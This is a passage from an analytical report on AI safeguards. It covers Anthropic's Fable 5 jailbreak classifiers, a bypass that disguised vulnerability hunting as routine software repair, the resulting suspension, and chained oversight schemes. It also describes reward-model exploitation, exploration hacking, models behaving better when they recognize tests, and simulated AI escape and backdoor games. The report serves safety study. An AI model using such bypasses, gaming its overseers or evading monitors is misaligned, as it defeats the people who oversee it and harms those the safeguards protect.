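These are strong results for a safeguard with no history of real use, but jailbreaks could still be common after launch. The public bounty produced about one narrow jailbreak per 500 hours. Anthropic has said that Fable 5 is deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If only 1,000 of them spent an hour a day trying, and succeeded at the same rate as the bounty's participants, they would find about two jailbreaks a day. Real attackers might do better, since participants could not automate their attacks through the developer interface or rewind a conversation after a block. The private bounty is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if its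 2,000 submissions had been independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%, or 150 successes in 100,000 attempts.

The UK government's AI Security Institute probably gave the best warning of what would follow. It got its first harmful answers within hours, and was still improving its attack when Fable 5 launched. It cautioned that the time its attacks took was a poor measure of the safeguards' strength, because the testing period was short and the setting unfamiliar. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks similarly called the protections "speed bumps rather than barricades" in SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*.

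### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. By June 12, the US government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models. The researchers got past the model's safeguards by presenting a search for security flaws as routine software repair. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

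Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to the report. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then issued a directive under US export control laws. It reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

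Under unusual pressure, Anthropic then reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier to target the reported behaviour. The government allowed a group of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The second claim matters because a determined user can try again. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer would have to notice the repeated failures and close the account, or ensure that a successful attempt gave the attacker little help.

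The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. This was probably hard to avoid because the bypass resembled one of the most common requests programmers make, so a classifier that reliably stops it will tend to block some genuine repairs too.

Fable 5 was available for about three days before the suspension and unavailable for almost 19. The suspension ended exposure to the bypass long before a technical fix was ready, but it cut off every user, nearly all of whom had nothing to do with the attack. A developer able to restrict one function, or one group of users, could have had the same time to prepare a fix with less disruption.

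### How serious the bypass was

The government has said little in public about its reasons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern, and that officials then provided evidence only verbally. The directive implies that the government considered the bypass serious enough to justify immediate action. Yet the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive, later tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

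Anthropic considered the bypass minor. It found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model, could reproduce the one exploit that had been demonstrated. Anthropic thought the request was of a probably harmless kind that its classifiers blocked only as a precaution. It warned that if every developer had to recall widely used models over narrow jailbreaks, nearly all new releases would stop.

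Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, examined the flaw independently. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that she found the bypass easy to carry out but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. She called for the government to lift the controls, arguing that security improves when defenders find the same bugs as attackers and fix them faster. Dozens of security experts joined her in an open letter to the Commerce Secretary. Senator Mark Warner questioned both the motive for the controls and the analysis behind them. In comments to CyberScoop, he pointed to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic and the administration's record of weakening other export controls.

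Both camps accepted that the bypass was simple. They disagreed about what it gave an attacker, which Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks treats as decisive. The scale, which the company is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has five levels from 0 to 4 and combines four scores:

- *Capability gain*: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
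- *Breadth*: how many different tasks or targets it works on.
- *Ease of weaponization*: how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- *Discoverability*: how easily an attacker could obtain it.

A simple bypass that anyone could stumble on would score high on the last two. But if the capability gain is zero, Anthropic stops the calculation and rates the jailbreak level 0, or informational. If other models really could do everything that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do, the bypass that led to its shutdown would be rated level 0.

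Anthropic's comparison is persuasive about the flaws in Amazon's report but less so about the technique. The same request, applied to other software, might have led Fable 5 to flaws that no weaker model could find. Testing the bypass on software with such flaws would show whether it unlocked the model's exceptional abilities or only its ordinary ones. Anthropic says the bypass exposed nothing unique to Mythos-class models, but the company had a large commercial interest in that conclusion and also wrote the scale.

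Measuring severity against existing tools also means that a jailbreak's rating falls as other tools improve. In an example from Anthropic, a jailbreak that reveals a famous software flaw is serious in 2021, when no tool could find the flaw, and trivial today, when every scanner can. The lower rating is reasonable for a flaw that most people have repaired. But if a harm remains hard to repair, it is a drawback that the rating would fall just because a competitor had released an equally dangerous model.

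After the suspension, Anthropic opened another bounty through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, and created a team to monitor reports of jailbreaks around the clock. If Amazon's finding had come through such a channel, Anthropic could have judged it against an agreed scale and started on a fix at once. The scale might also have given the government a recognized basis for deciding whether to wait or act.

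### Blocking broadly at launch

Anthropic knew that its classifiers would make mistakes, so it set them to err on the side of blocking too much. They block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls the *safety margin*. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier then reaches only this band and not the harmful material. For Fable 5, the company made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

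A simple calculation shows why a wide margin makes sense when a classifier is young. Let q be the probability that a request is harmful, as far as the classifier can tell. Let B be the cost of blocking a harmless request and M the cost of letting a harmful one through. Blocking is the better choice when q × M > (1 − q) × B, which means when

q > B / (B + M).

If missing a harmful request is 10,000 times as bad as wrongly blocking a harmless one, the system should block anything with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. A new classifier can rarely rule out harm with that much confidence. It may be unable to distinguish a student's question about viruses from an early step towards a weapon, so it has to block both. As it learns to tell them apart, more requests drop below the threshold, and false positives fall without the developer becoming more willing to take risks.

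Falling back to another model also makes B smaller, because a blocked user still gets an answer from a capable model instead of an outright refusal. A smaller B justifies blocking more.

In the extreme case, biology, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all queries blocked, including everyday questions about symptoms and test results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could outperform experts on some complex tasks, that harmful and beneficial research often look alike, and that a single failure could be catastrophic. A safeguard that improves only after successful attacks is useless against such a harm. Anthropic could have held the model back until it had a more precise classifier, but estimated that this would delay general access by weeks or months.

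On August 7, Anthropic replaced the classifier with a version retrained on newly generated data. It had also consulted internal and external experts and rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions to Fable 5 about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks, so the model is unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

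The update came 59 days after launch, and Fable 5 had been available for about 40 of those days. During that time, the new classifier's weakness mainly inconvenienced users. That is much better than a period of undetected misuse, and it is the clearest case of a developer shifting the burden of early weaknesses from potential victims to users. It is harder to judge how much narrowing the classifier reduced safety. Anthropic checked that it still "generally" triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but gave a figure only for the fall in fallbacks.

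### What users pay

At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, found the safeguards annoying but defended them in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argued that without broad safeguards there would have been no general release, so people who complained about being sent to Opus 5% of the time would have been using it 100% of the time.

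That argument is convincing for the average user, but some users may be blocked far more often than others. If 4% of users work in security or biology and get a fallback in every session, and everyone else gets one in 1% of sessions, the overall rate is still about 5%. Fable 5 would then have offered those specialists nothing beyond Opus in their own field.

Complaints from security researchers fit this picture. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM as saying that the model refused anything even loosely connected with security, including reading a blog post. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, found that a request to write secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards. After the relaunch, Moussouris criticized "trigger-happy guardrails" that hinder defenders while the bugs remain in place for others to find. The simple formula leaves out the harm she describes. When a false positive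 blocks a defender, it may harm everyone who uses the software that the defender would have repaired. Stokel-Walker (2026) raised the same dilemma about the suspension in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*.

Users also give up some privacy. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic on Mythos-class models, including traffic from business customers. It uses the data to look for new jailbreaks, attacks spread over many requests and false positives, but not to train new Claude models. Maor advised organizations in regulated industries to check whether this is compatible with their legal duties before using the models for sensitive work. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases. This protects customers, but if someone reports a jailbreak 40 days after its first use, the company may be unable to see what the earliest users did with it.

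### When the feedback is wrong

Generating variants of each observed attack makes rapid response effective, but it also multiplies mistakes. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, one observed example could produce 1,000 variants. If a monitoring system mistakes a harmless conversation for a jailbreak, the classifier may train on 1,000 harmless texts labelled as attacks. An attacker could cause such mistakes on purpose by making ordinary requests look like jailbreaks until the classifier starts blocking legitimate customers.

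The check for new false positives should catch this if the test includes sensitive but legitimate questions, such as those a nurse or a security engineer might ask, because an overcautious classifier is most likely to block those. Peng and colleagues used real conversations from a collection whose compilers had filtered out inappropriate content, so it probably contains few such questions. A developer needs a separate test set for each profession whose legitimate questions resemble misuse.

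Complaints can mislead a developer in the opposite direction, because if the developer relaxes the classifier wherever enough users object, attackers have a reason to object too. The many accounts that describe a request as innocent may all belong to one person, as in a Sybil attack on a reputation system. Anthropic used outside experts for the biology update, which was slower than counting complaints but harder to manipulate.

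Broad blocking can also reduce the evidence a developer needs to narrow it. A doctor whose first three questions go to a weaker model may stop asking or move to another company's product. The remaining traffic then contains fewer legitimate medical questions, and the share of blocked requests that are harmful appears to rise. A developer that relied only on this traffic might conclude that its classifier had become more accurate, when the change came from wrongly blocked users leaving.

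### What carries over to the next model

Some of this protection carries over to a new model version. The stored attacks, the constitution and the test sets are all text that a developer can reuse. A classifier that reads only text can screen the new model's conversations from the first day, although the new model may phrase things differently or have abilities that the old rules don't cover.

Refusal training and probes do not transfer so easily. Refusal training changes the old model's weights, so the developer has to repeat the training on the new model and test whether it worked. A probe reads one model's internal computations, which differ from another model's. When Anthropic used Opus 4.8 as a stand-in for Fable 5 in the public bounty, it trained a separate probe on the same data and warned that the two systems were therefore not identical. Similarly, a thousand hours of testing on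 one generation's model and probe is only indirect evidence about the next generation's.

Each change also makes some of what attackers have learned out of date. Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt an attack on an earlier version of the safeguards to the version that Anthropic launched. Frequent changes to a classifier can therefore slow attackers down, even when a particular change does not make the classifier stronger on average. The benefit is smaller against a bypass as simple as the one in Amazon's report, which an attacker can try on every new version in minutes.

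The requests a developer allows may also change from one model to the next. Anthropic designed the safeguards of Fable 5.1, the next version, to block the same risky exchanges as before but permit some searches for vulnerabilities. Some requests that counted as bypasses in June may therefore be ordinary uses of the new version. Old examples labeled "attack" would then train the new classifier to block requests the developer now wants to allow, so the developer has to relabel them before reusing them.

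## Oversight schemes in which each overseer is built on the last

Refusal training and misuse classifiers depend on someone who can recognize a harmful answer. A biologist or a security engineer usually can, but this is harder when an AI system produces work that no person can easily check, such as a long research project or a very large program. Researchers have proposed bootstrapped oversight for such cases, which starts with a modest system whose work people can judge themselves.

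### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a version called *iterated amplification*. A person, H, works with several copies of a model, X, whose answers are random at first. One round has four steps:

1. H takes a question and splits it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of X answer the smaller questions.
3. H combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
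4. X trains on the result, so that it learns to answer the original question directly.

X is now slightly better than before, so H and X together can answer slightly harder questions in the next round.

One experiment uses a rule that rearranges 64 items. The task is to find where a given item ends up after many applications of the rule, but H can look up the effect of only one application at a time. In the first round, H looks up two applications in a row without help from X, and X learns to give the result of both at once. In the second round, H asks X where the item goes after two applications, then asks again from the new position, which gives the result of four. In the next three rounds, X learns to answer for eight, 16 and then 32 applications, although H never does more than join two answers together. In practice the rounds overlap, because all the steps run in parallel.

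To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and this imitator helps produce X's training data. Christiano and colleagues tried five tasks, all with a hand-written program in place of H. Training needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to that program per task, whereas a model that learned from correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. X learned almost as quickly as that model but used about twice the computation per question.

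The loop can therefore work without an outside source of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues accept that their experiments don't show whether people can break real problems into parts. One of their examples, choosing between two designs for a city's transport system, involves forecasts and value judgements that don't divide as neatly as a mathematical rule.

### Recursive reward modelling

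*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts from feedback instead of questions. A user judges how well an AI agent has done, and a *reward model* learns to predict those judgements. The agent then learns by trial and error to earn high scores from the reward model. The user doesn't have to judge every attempt, but the method works only if the user can judge some of them.

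For harder tasks, Leike and colleagues repeat the process. Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every piece of feedback would take far too long, so the user first trains simpler agents to summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. The user can judge these agents unaided, for instance by comparing a summary with a few chapters. In the second round, the user reads these agents' reports and scores the novels, a new reward model learns from the scores, and the novel-writing agent is trained to earn high scores from that model. That agent, or one like it, could then help people judge something harder still.

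The scheme assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it. This is plausible for novels and for research papers, which reviewers assess in far less time than the research took. The scheme also requires the user to think of everything that matters. If no assistant checks for plagiarism, an agent that plagiarizes the best chapters of its novel may get excellent scores. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the list of checks and another look for omissions.

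As the rounds continue, the user leaves more of the judging to the assistants, much as some learning systems ask for help less often as they gain experience.

### The first link

After a few rounds of bootstrapped oversight, a developer has trained assistants, methods that have worked before and a track record of how earlier systems behaved. If the developer erased the assistants, people could no longer judge the newest system properly, and the protection would drop at once. Bootstrapped oversight is therefore a history-dependent safeguard. The track record alone affects only people's confidence in the safeguard.

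In the first round of amplification, X, the model being trained, contributes nothing useful, so the first overseer is simply a person. Nobody has tested the chain of overseers at that point, but the person can answer the questions alone and somebody else can check the answers. The first overseer is therefore as good as human judgement on fairly easy tasks. This is better than having no overseer, but Anthropic's study of people approving Claude Code's commands showed that human judgement is not always reliable.

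Occasional mistakes by H may do little harm, since X learns from many examples, but a consistent bias is worse. If H tends to prefer answers that sound confident, X learns to sound confident, and H then uses those answers to judge the next round. The error persists, just as an SSH client keeps trusting an impostor's key that it stored at the first connection.

Agreement between the model and its overseer would not reveal the bias. Christiano and colleagues moved X to larger problems once it correctly predicted at least 85% of its training answers, but those answers came from the imitator and X together, so X could easily pass this test even if H were biased. A developer can guard against this by setting aside some problems whose answers are known from another source, such as weeks of work by several experts, and testing every new overseer on them.

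The hardest moment may come just after the first link, when people first rely on an assistant for something they cannot check themselves. If they have tested it only on easy work, its good record is weak evidence of how it will do on harder work.

### When the overseer stands still

An agent can also learn to exploit a well-trained overseer. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment with Atari video games in which researchers trained a reward model, froze it, and then trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its actual score in the game collapsed. It had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly rated highly, and there was no further human feedback to correct the mistake.

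A long record didn't protect this reward model, because the new agent explored situations the record didn't cover. Leike and colleagues therefore recommend collecting feedback while the agent trains, so that the user can spot and close loopholes. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a related precaution for iterated amplification. The person and the model's copies together inspect the model whenever it changes.

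The Atari agent found the loophole by accident while training in a laboratory, and nobody was harmed. Unlike the malicious skills on ClawHub and the bypass of Claude Fable 5, this was not real-world exploitation. The case also does not show how often something similar would happen to a chain of overseers in ordinary use.

### How errors compound

If each step in a chain preserves the intended behaviour with probability 0.95, ten steps preserve it with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors accumulate this way or whether a well-designed process would dampen them.

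The multiplication is correct if 0.95 is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones have succeeded. A developer would probably measure this chance on early steps, where people can still tell success from failure, and assume that it applies to later ones. That assumption may be too optimistic, because later systems are harder to judge. If the chance of success falls by one percentage point per step, from 0.95 at the first to 0.86 at the tenth, the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.37.

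The 0.60 figure can be too low when steps share causes of failure. Suppose a training method is either sound, so that every step works, or unsound, so that the first step fails. If 95% of such methods are sound, each step taken alone has a 95% chance of success, and so does the whole chain. Real cases lie somewhere between this case and fully independent steps. A shared cause also makes early successes more informative, since a method that has survived several steps is more likely to be sound, provided that someone would have noticed a failure.

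Correction matters more than either of these. If people catch and repair half of all failures before the next step, the probability that the behaviour is as intended after ten steps rises from 0.60 to 0.78. Raising it to 0.95 would require catching about 90% of failures. Repairs can also come later. If each step has a one in five chance of restoring a chain that has gone wrong, the probability levels off at 0.80 as the chain grows.

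Leike and colleagues suggest using groups of agents to dampen mistakes. If three overseers decide by majority and each is independently right 95% of the time, a step succeeds with probability 0.993 and ten steps all succeed with probability 0.93. But three copies of one model are not independent. If they share a blind spot, all three will miss the same failure and the extra votes won't help. The calculation therefore overestimates the chance of success, whereas in the example of the sound and unsound methods a shared cause led to an underestimate.

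Treating each step as a success or failure also hides slow drift. If each overseer tolerates a successor 2% more careless than itself, every step may look fine, but after ten steps the newest system is 22% more careless than the first. Comparing the newest system with a much older one would make the change easier to see, as with the slowly poisoned anomaly detectors.

### Experiments with weak overseers

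*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023), from OpenAI, was an early test of a single link in such a chain. The researchers trained a small model on correct answers, then used its imperfect answers to train a much larger model, the student. They compared the student with a copy of the larger model trained on correct answers. If the small model scores 60%, the student 80% and the copy 90%, the student has recovered two thirds of the gap between the small model and the copy. With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 and an adjustment that reinforced the student's own confident answers, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. In chess puzzles, training through a series of increasingly large models worked better than using the small model to train the largest one directly.

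A student can therefore outperform its teacher, probably because it already has much of the relevant knowledge and the teacher only has to bring it out. *EnsemW2S* (2024) improved the student further by combining several weak supervisors. But the teachers in the OpenAI experiment were small models, whose mistakes may differ from a person's, and the student had no incentive to deceive.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens when the stronger system is an opponent. They had language models play four games, each with an overseer and an adversary told to defeat it, and measured how skill in each role grew with general ability. For general ability they used Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people choose between models' answers. By the Elo formula, an overseer rated G beats an adversary rated H with probability

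1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance, and a player rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

They then estimated the chance of success for a chain in which each overseen model becomes the next overseer. Every step has to succeed, so they multiplied the chances of success at each step. The table gives the results for a final system rated 400 points above the first overseer, using the best number of steps for each game.

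| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

A judge who picks a side at random wins half the time, so the debate figure is less encouraging than it looks. But more capable judges did better in debate while more capable debaters gained almost nothing, as a designer would want. In the backdoor game, greater ability helped the attacker more than the reviewer, mainly because stronger models wrote more programs that worked. They were no better at hiding a working backdoor.

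Smaller steps narrow the gap between each overseer and the system it checks, but they also mean more steps, and oversight can fail at any of them. Which effect is larger depends on whether the game favours the overseer. Suppose that skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability and that the final system is 800 points above the first overseer. The formula then gives the following chances of success for different values of the overseer's advantage, in points, over an adversary of equal general ability.

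| Overseer's advantage | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 400 points | 9% | 25% | 33% |
| 800 points | 50% | 83% | 88% |

A longer chain of overseers helps a great deal if checking is easier than cheating, but makes matters worse if it isn't. Bootstrapping is therefore worth attempting only if evaluation is easier than production, as Leike and colleagues assumed in 2018.

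Engels and colleagues also consider a developer who repeats the whole process for every new generation of AI and permanently loses control if it ever fails. With a 5% chance of failure each time, the probability of still being in control falls to one half after 13 or 14 generations. With the 48.3% failure rate estimated for debate, it falls to about one half after one generation.

These percentages are not forecasts for real systems. Engels and colleagues measured only single contests and calculated the results for chains from them, and they acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors compound or shrink. The adversaries were only prompted to play that part, and the experiments used models such as GPT-4o that are now well behind the frontier. The method is more useful than the numbers, because a developer could use it to measure how quickly overseers and adversaries improve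 on a realistic task, then decide whether the next step is small enough.

### Whether the danger comes early

A chain of AI overseers may be safest early on, when its record is shortest, because the first systems are the least capable, the easiest for people to check and the least able to do damage if the checks fail. In a marketplace, by contrast, the first fraudster can be as skilled as any later one.

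The harm integral for the early period multiplies the breach rate by the harm per breach, so expected harm can rise even as oversight improves. If oversight fails with probability 10% for the first system and 2% for the fifth, the chance of failure has fallen by a factor of five. But if the fifth system could do 1,000 times as much damage as the first, the expected harm is 200 times as large.

Anthropic's recent models illustrate the problem, though the company does not rely on a formal chain like those in the 2018 papers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked the assessment for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk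 of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

If the risk is low mainly because models have limited capability, the absence of catastrophes so far is weak evidence that the overseers work, because a model too weak to cause a catastrophe would leave a clean record under good or bad oversight. Anthropic argues, in part, that experience with its earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. That experience is relevant to how its training methods tend to work, but it carries less weight if the next model can do things its predecessors could not. Among the limitations of its assessment, Anthropic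 lists that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

Tests can replace some of the missing record, because a developer can put a model in a simulated situation where misbehaviour would be possible but harmless. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, and disagreed mainly about how sensitive these tests were. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real work. A more capable model may be better at spotting the signs of a test, so a test that worked on one generation may fail on the next.

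Models' limited capabilities may not provide protection for much longer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated AI research was low for the models Anthropic had in mid-July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for that risk.

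Bootstrapped oversight is therefore a history-dependent safeguard, but its danger follows a different pattern from the others. Each more capable system starts a new early window, because nobody has tried the existing overseers on it. The first window is probably the least dangerous. Later ones deserve more caution, so the overseers' longer record by then would be a poor reason to relax the checks.

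### The debate safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to rely on debate training, one of these methods. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judge decides which is right, and the winner gets the reward. The hope is that a false answer is easier to attack than to defend, so that honesty becomes the best strategy even when the debaters know far more than the judge.

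The safety case covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. It rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well make mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the share of mistakes below a limit, ε.
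4. Mistakes at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim fails if a debater engages in *exploration hacking*, which means avoiding certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For instance, a debater might never use its best counterarguments against a dishonest answer, which would make its record of play look better than it should. Buhl and colleagues list several ways to detect exploration hacking but say that nobody currently knows how to rule it out.

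The second claim is threatened by *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find with the computing power available. In older forms of debate, a dishonest debater could use one to force a draw. Buhl and colleagues rely on a newer form in which one system breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, with rewards designed to make obfuscation a losing strategy. The claim also depends on people rewarding correct answers reliably enough, so the quality of the first human link still matters.

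Training continues during deployment because the agent will meet questions unlike those it trained on. Buhl and colleagues cite a result for a perfect training objective. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, k the number of decisions the agent makes before retraining, and T the total number of decisions. The total loss, compared with an ideally behaved system, can then stay within a fixed multiple of

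ρ × k × √T.

Dividing by T shows that the limit on the average loss per decision falls as 1/√T, the same rate as a reliability growth slope of 0.5. The guarantee is therefore weakest at the start. The total loss over T decisions can never exceed ρ × T, so if the fixed multiple is 1, the formula gives no tighter limit until T exceeds k². An agent that makes 100 decisions between retrainings would have to make 10,000 decisions to reach that point. With ten decisions between retrainings, it would need only 100, so cutting the delay tenfold shortens this early period a hundredfold.

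The agent may behave well from its first decision because it has already been through debate training. But early on, the developer has to rely on the first two claims without the formula.

The formula is also useless if one decision can be catastrophic. Suppose the agent makes mistakes in 0.1% of cases, or about ten in 10,000 decisions. If each mistake wastes a day of a researcher's time, the company loses ten days and retraining reduces the number of later mistakes. But if one of the ten let a dangerous system escape, there would be no later decisions to improve, and ρ in the formula would be as large as everything at stake. An average error rate also doesn't show which cases go wrong, and a system with aims of its own would save its errors for the decisions that mattered most.

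Buhl and colleagues therefore limit what the agent can do. One copy only talks with the developers and cannot run code. Another copy runs experiments in a data centre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in which it might do one to two weeks of human work. It returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The developers log and monitor conversations with the first copy and exclude questions that depend on value judgements, where people's biases would be hardest to correct. Buhl and colleagues also assume that the agent is not extremely superhuman.

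Even so, a research result can matter long after the data centre has been reset. If the agent wrongly reports that a method for training the next system is safe, and the company relies on this to build that system, that one report could do damage that retraining the agent would not undo. The setting is low-stakes only if people repeat important experiments, or check them in some other way, before acting on the results. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument of this kind, though they expect better techniques to help.

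*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases in general for justifying a system after it has been built. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch partly does this by including training after deployment. For a chain of overseers, the safety case would also have to cover when the agent starts helping to judge its successor, because a mistake that was tolerable in the agent's own research might then become part of the next overseer.

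## How fast to widen access while the record is short

The debate sketch limits the harm from mistakes by restricting what the agent can do. A developer can also limit harm with a *staged release*, opening the system to few users or uses first and widening access as evidence accumulates. Early on, much of that evidence is that nothing has gone wrong yet, so how fast the developer can safely widen access depends on how much a clean record shows about the system's safety.

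### What accident-free use proves

Suppose a system has completed n independent trials without failing, and every trial has the same unknown probability of failure, p. The chance of this record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% if p is 3/n and smaller if p is larger. Statisticians therefore treat 3/n as a 95% upper bound on p, a shortcut known as the *rule of three*. By this rule, a delivery robot that has made 1,000 trips without failing may still fail as often as once in 333 trips.

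Showing that a system meets a strict safety target takes a very long record. In the United States, about one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that a new type of self-driving car would need 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as the average US driver. The rule of three, which divides three by the target rate, gives this figure for 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurred during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

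Evidence from before the road test, such as simulations, can reduce the mileage needed. Suppose an assessor is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than the target. Reaching 95% confidence means raising the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, so the driving record has to multiply them by about 2.1. In the worst case, the alternative is a car only just worse than the target. That car would have a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, whereas the much safer car would almost certainly do so. Driving that far without a death would therefore raise the assessor's confidence to 95%.

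This is an example of *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend and then works out the least favourable conclusion compatible with them. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state how likely every possible failure rate is before seeing the record.

### The confidence horizon

Even 69 million miles is more than a pilot fleet can drive. Bishop and colleagues therefore ask how likely the system is to avoid accidents for a limited time. The *confidence horizon* is how much longer the system can operate with a stated confidence, based on its record so far, that it will have no accident.

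The calculation starts from a prior probability, P, that the system has no fault that could cause an accident. If it does have one, each trial causes an accident with an unknown probability q. Let x = (1 − q)^T be the chance that a faulty system would get through T trials without an accident. After T clean trials, the probability of another k × T clean trials is, by Bayes' theorem,

[P + (1 − P) × x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P) × x].

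Nobody knows q, so the assessor uses the value that makes this probability lowest. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) notes that no spread of values for q gives a more pessimistic prediction than the worst single value. That value lies between the extremes, because a fault with a high q would probably have caused an accident already and a fault with a tiny q will probably stay hidden.

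For P = 0.92 and k = 5, the worst x is about 0.69. After 1,000 clean trips, this corresponds to a fault that causes an accident about once in 2,700 trips. Such a fault had a 69% chance of staying hidden so far, and it has an 84% chance of causing an accident in the next 5,000 trips. The clean record has lowered the probability that the system is faulty from 8% to 5.7%. The chance of an accident is therefore 84% of 5.7%, or 4.8%, so the record supports 95% confidence that the next 5,000 trips, five times the number already completed, will be free of accidents.

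The table gives horizons for 95% confidence, from figures by Bishop and colleagues. Each horizon is a multiple of past operation for a fixed fleet, or of the time since production began for a fleet that grows by the same number of vehicles each month.

| Prior probability of no dangerous fault | Fixed fleet | Steadily growing fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.82 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.90 | 3 | 1.0 |
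| 0.92 | 5 | 1.45 |
| 0.93 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 9 |

Raising the prior from 0.90 to 0.93 more than triples the horizon for a fixed fleet, yet few assessors could justify choosing one value over the other. Bishop and colleagues accept that confidence over a long horizon has to come mostly from the prior.

The record also cannot justify the first stage, because there is no record yet. In the worst case a fault causes an accident at once, so a prior of 0.92 leaves an 8% chance of an accident during the pilot. An accident in the pilot therefore has to be tolerable. Only a faulty system can have an accident, so if the prior is right, the chance of ever having one is at most 8%. Later stages do not each add another 5%, as they might in a chain of overseers.

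### Growing fleets

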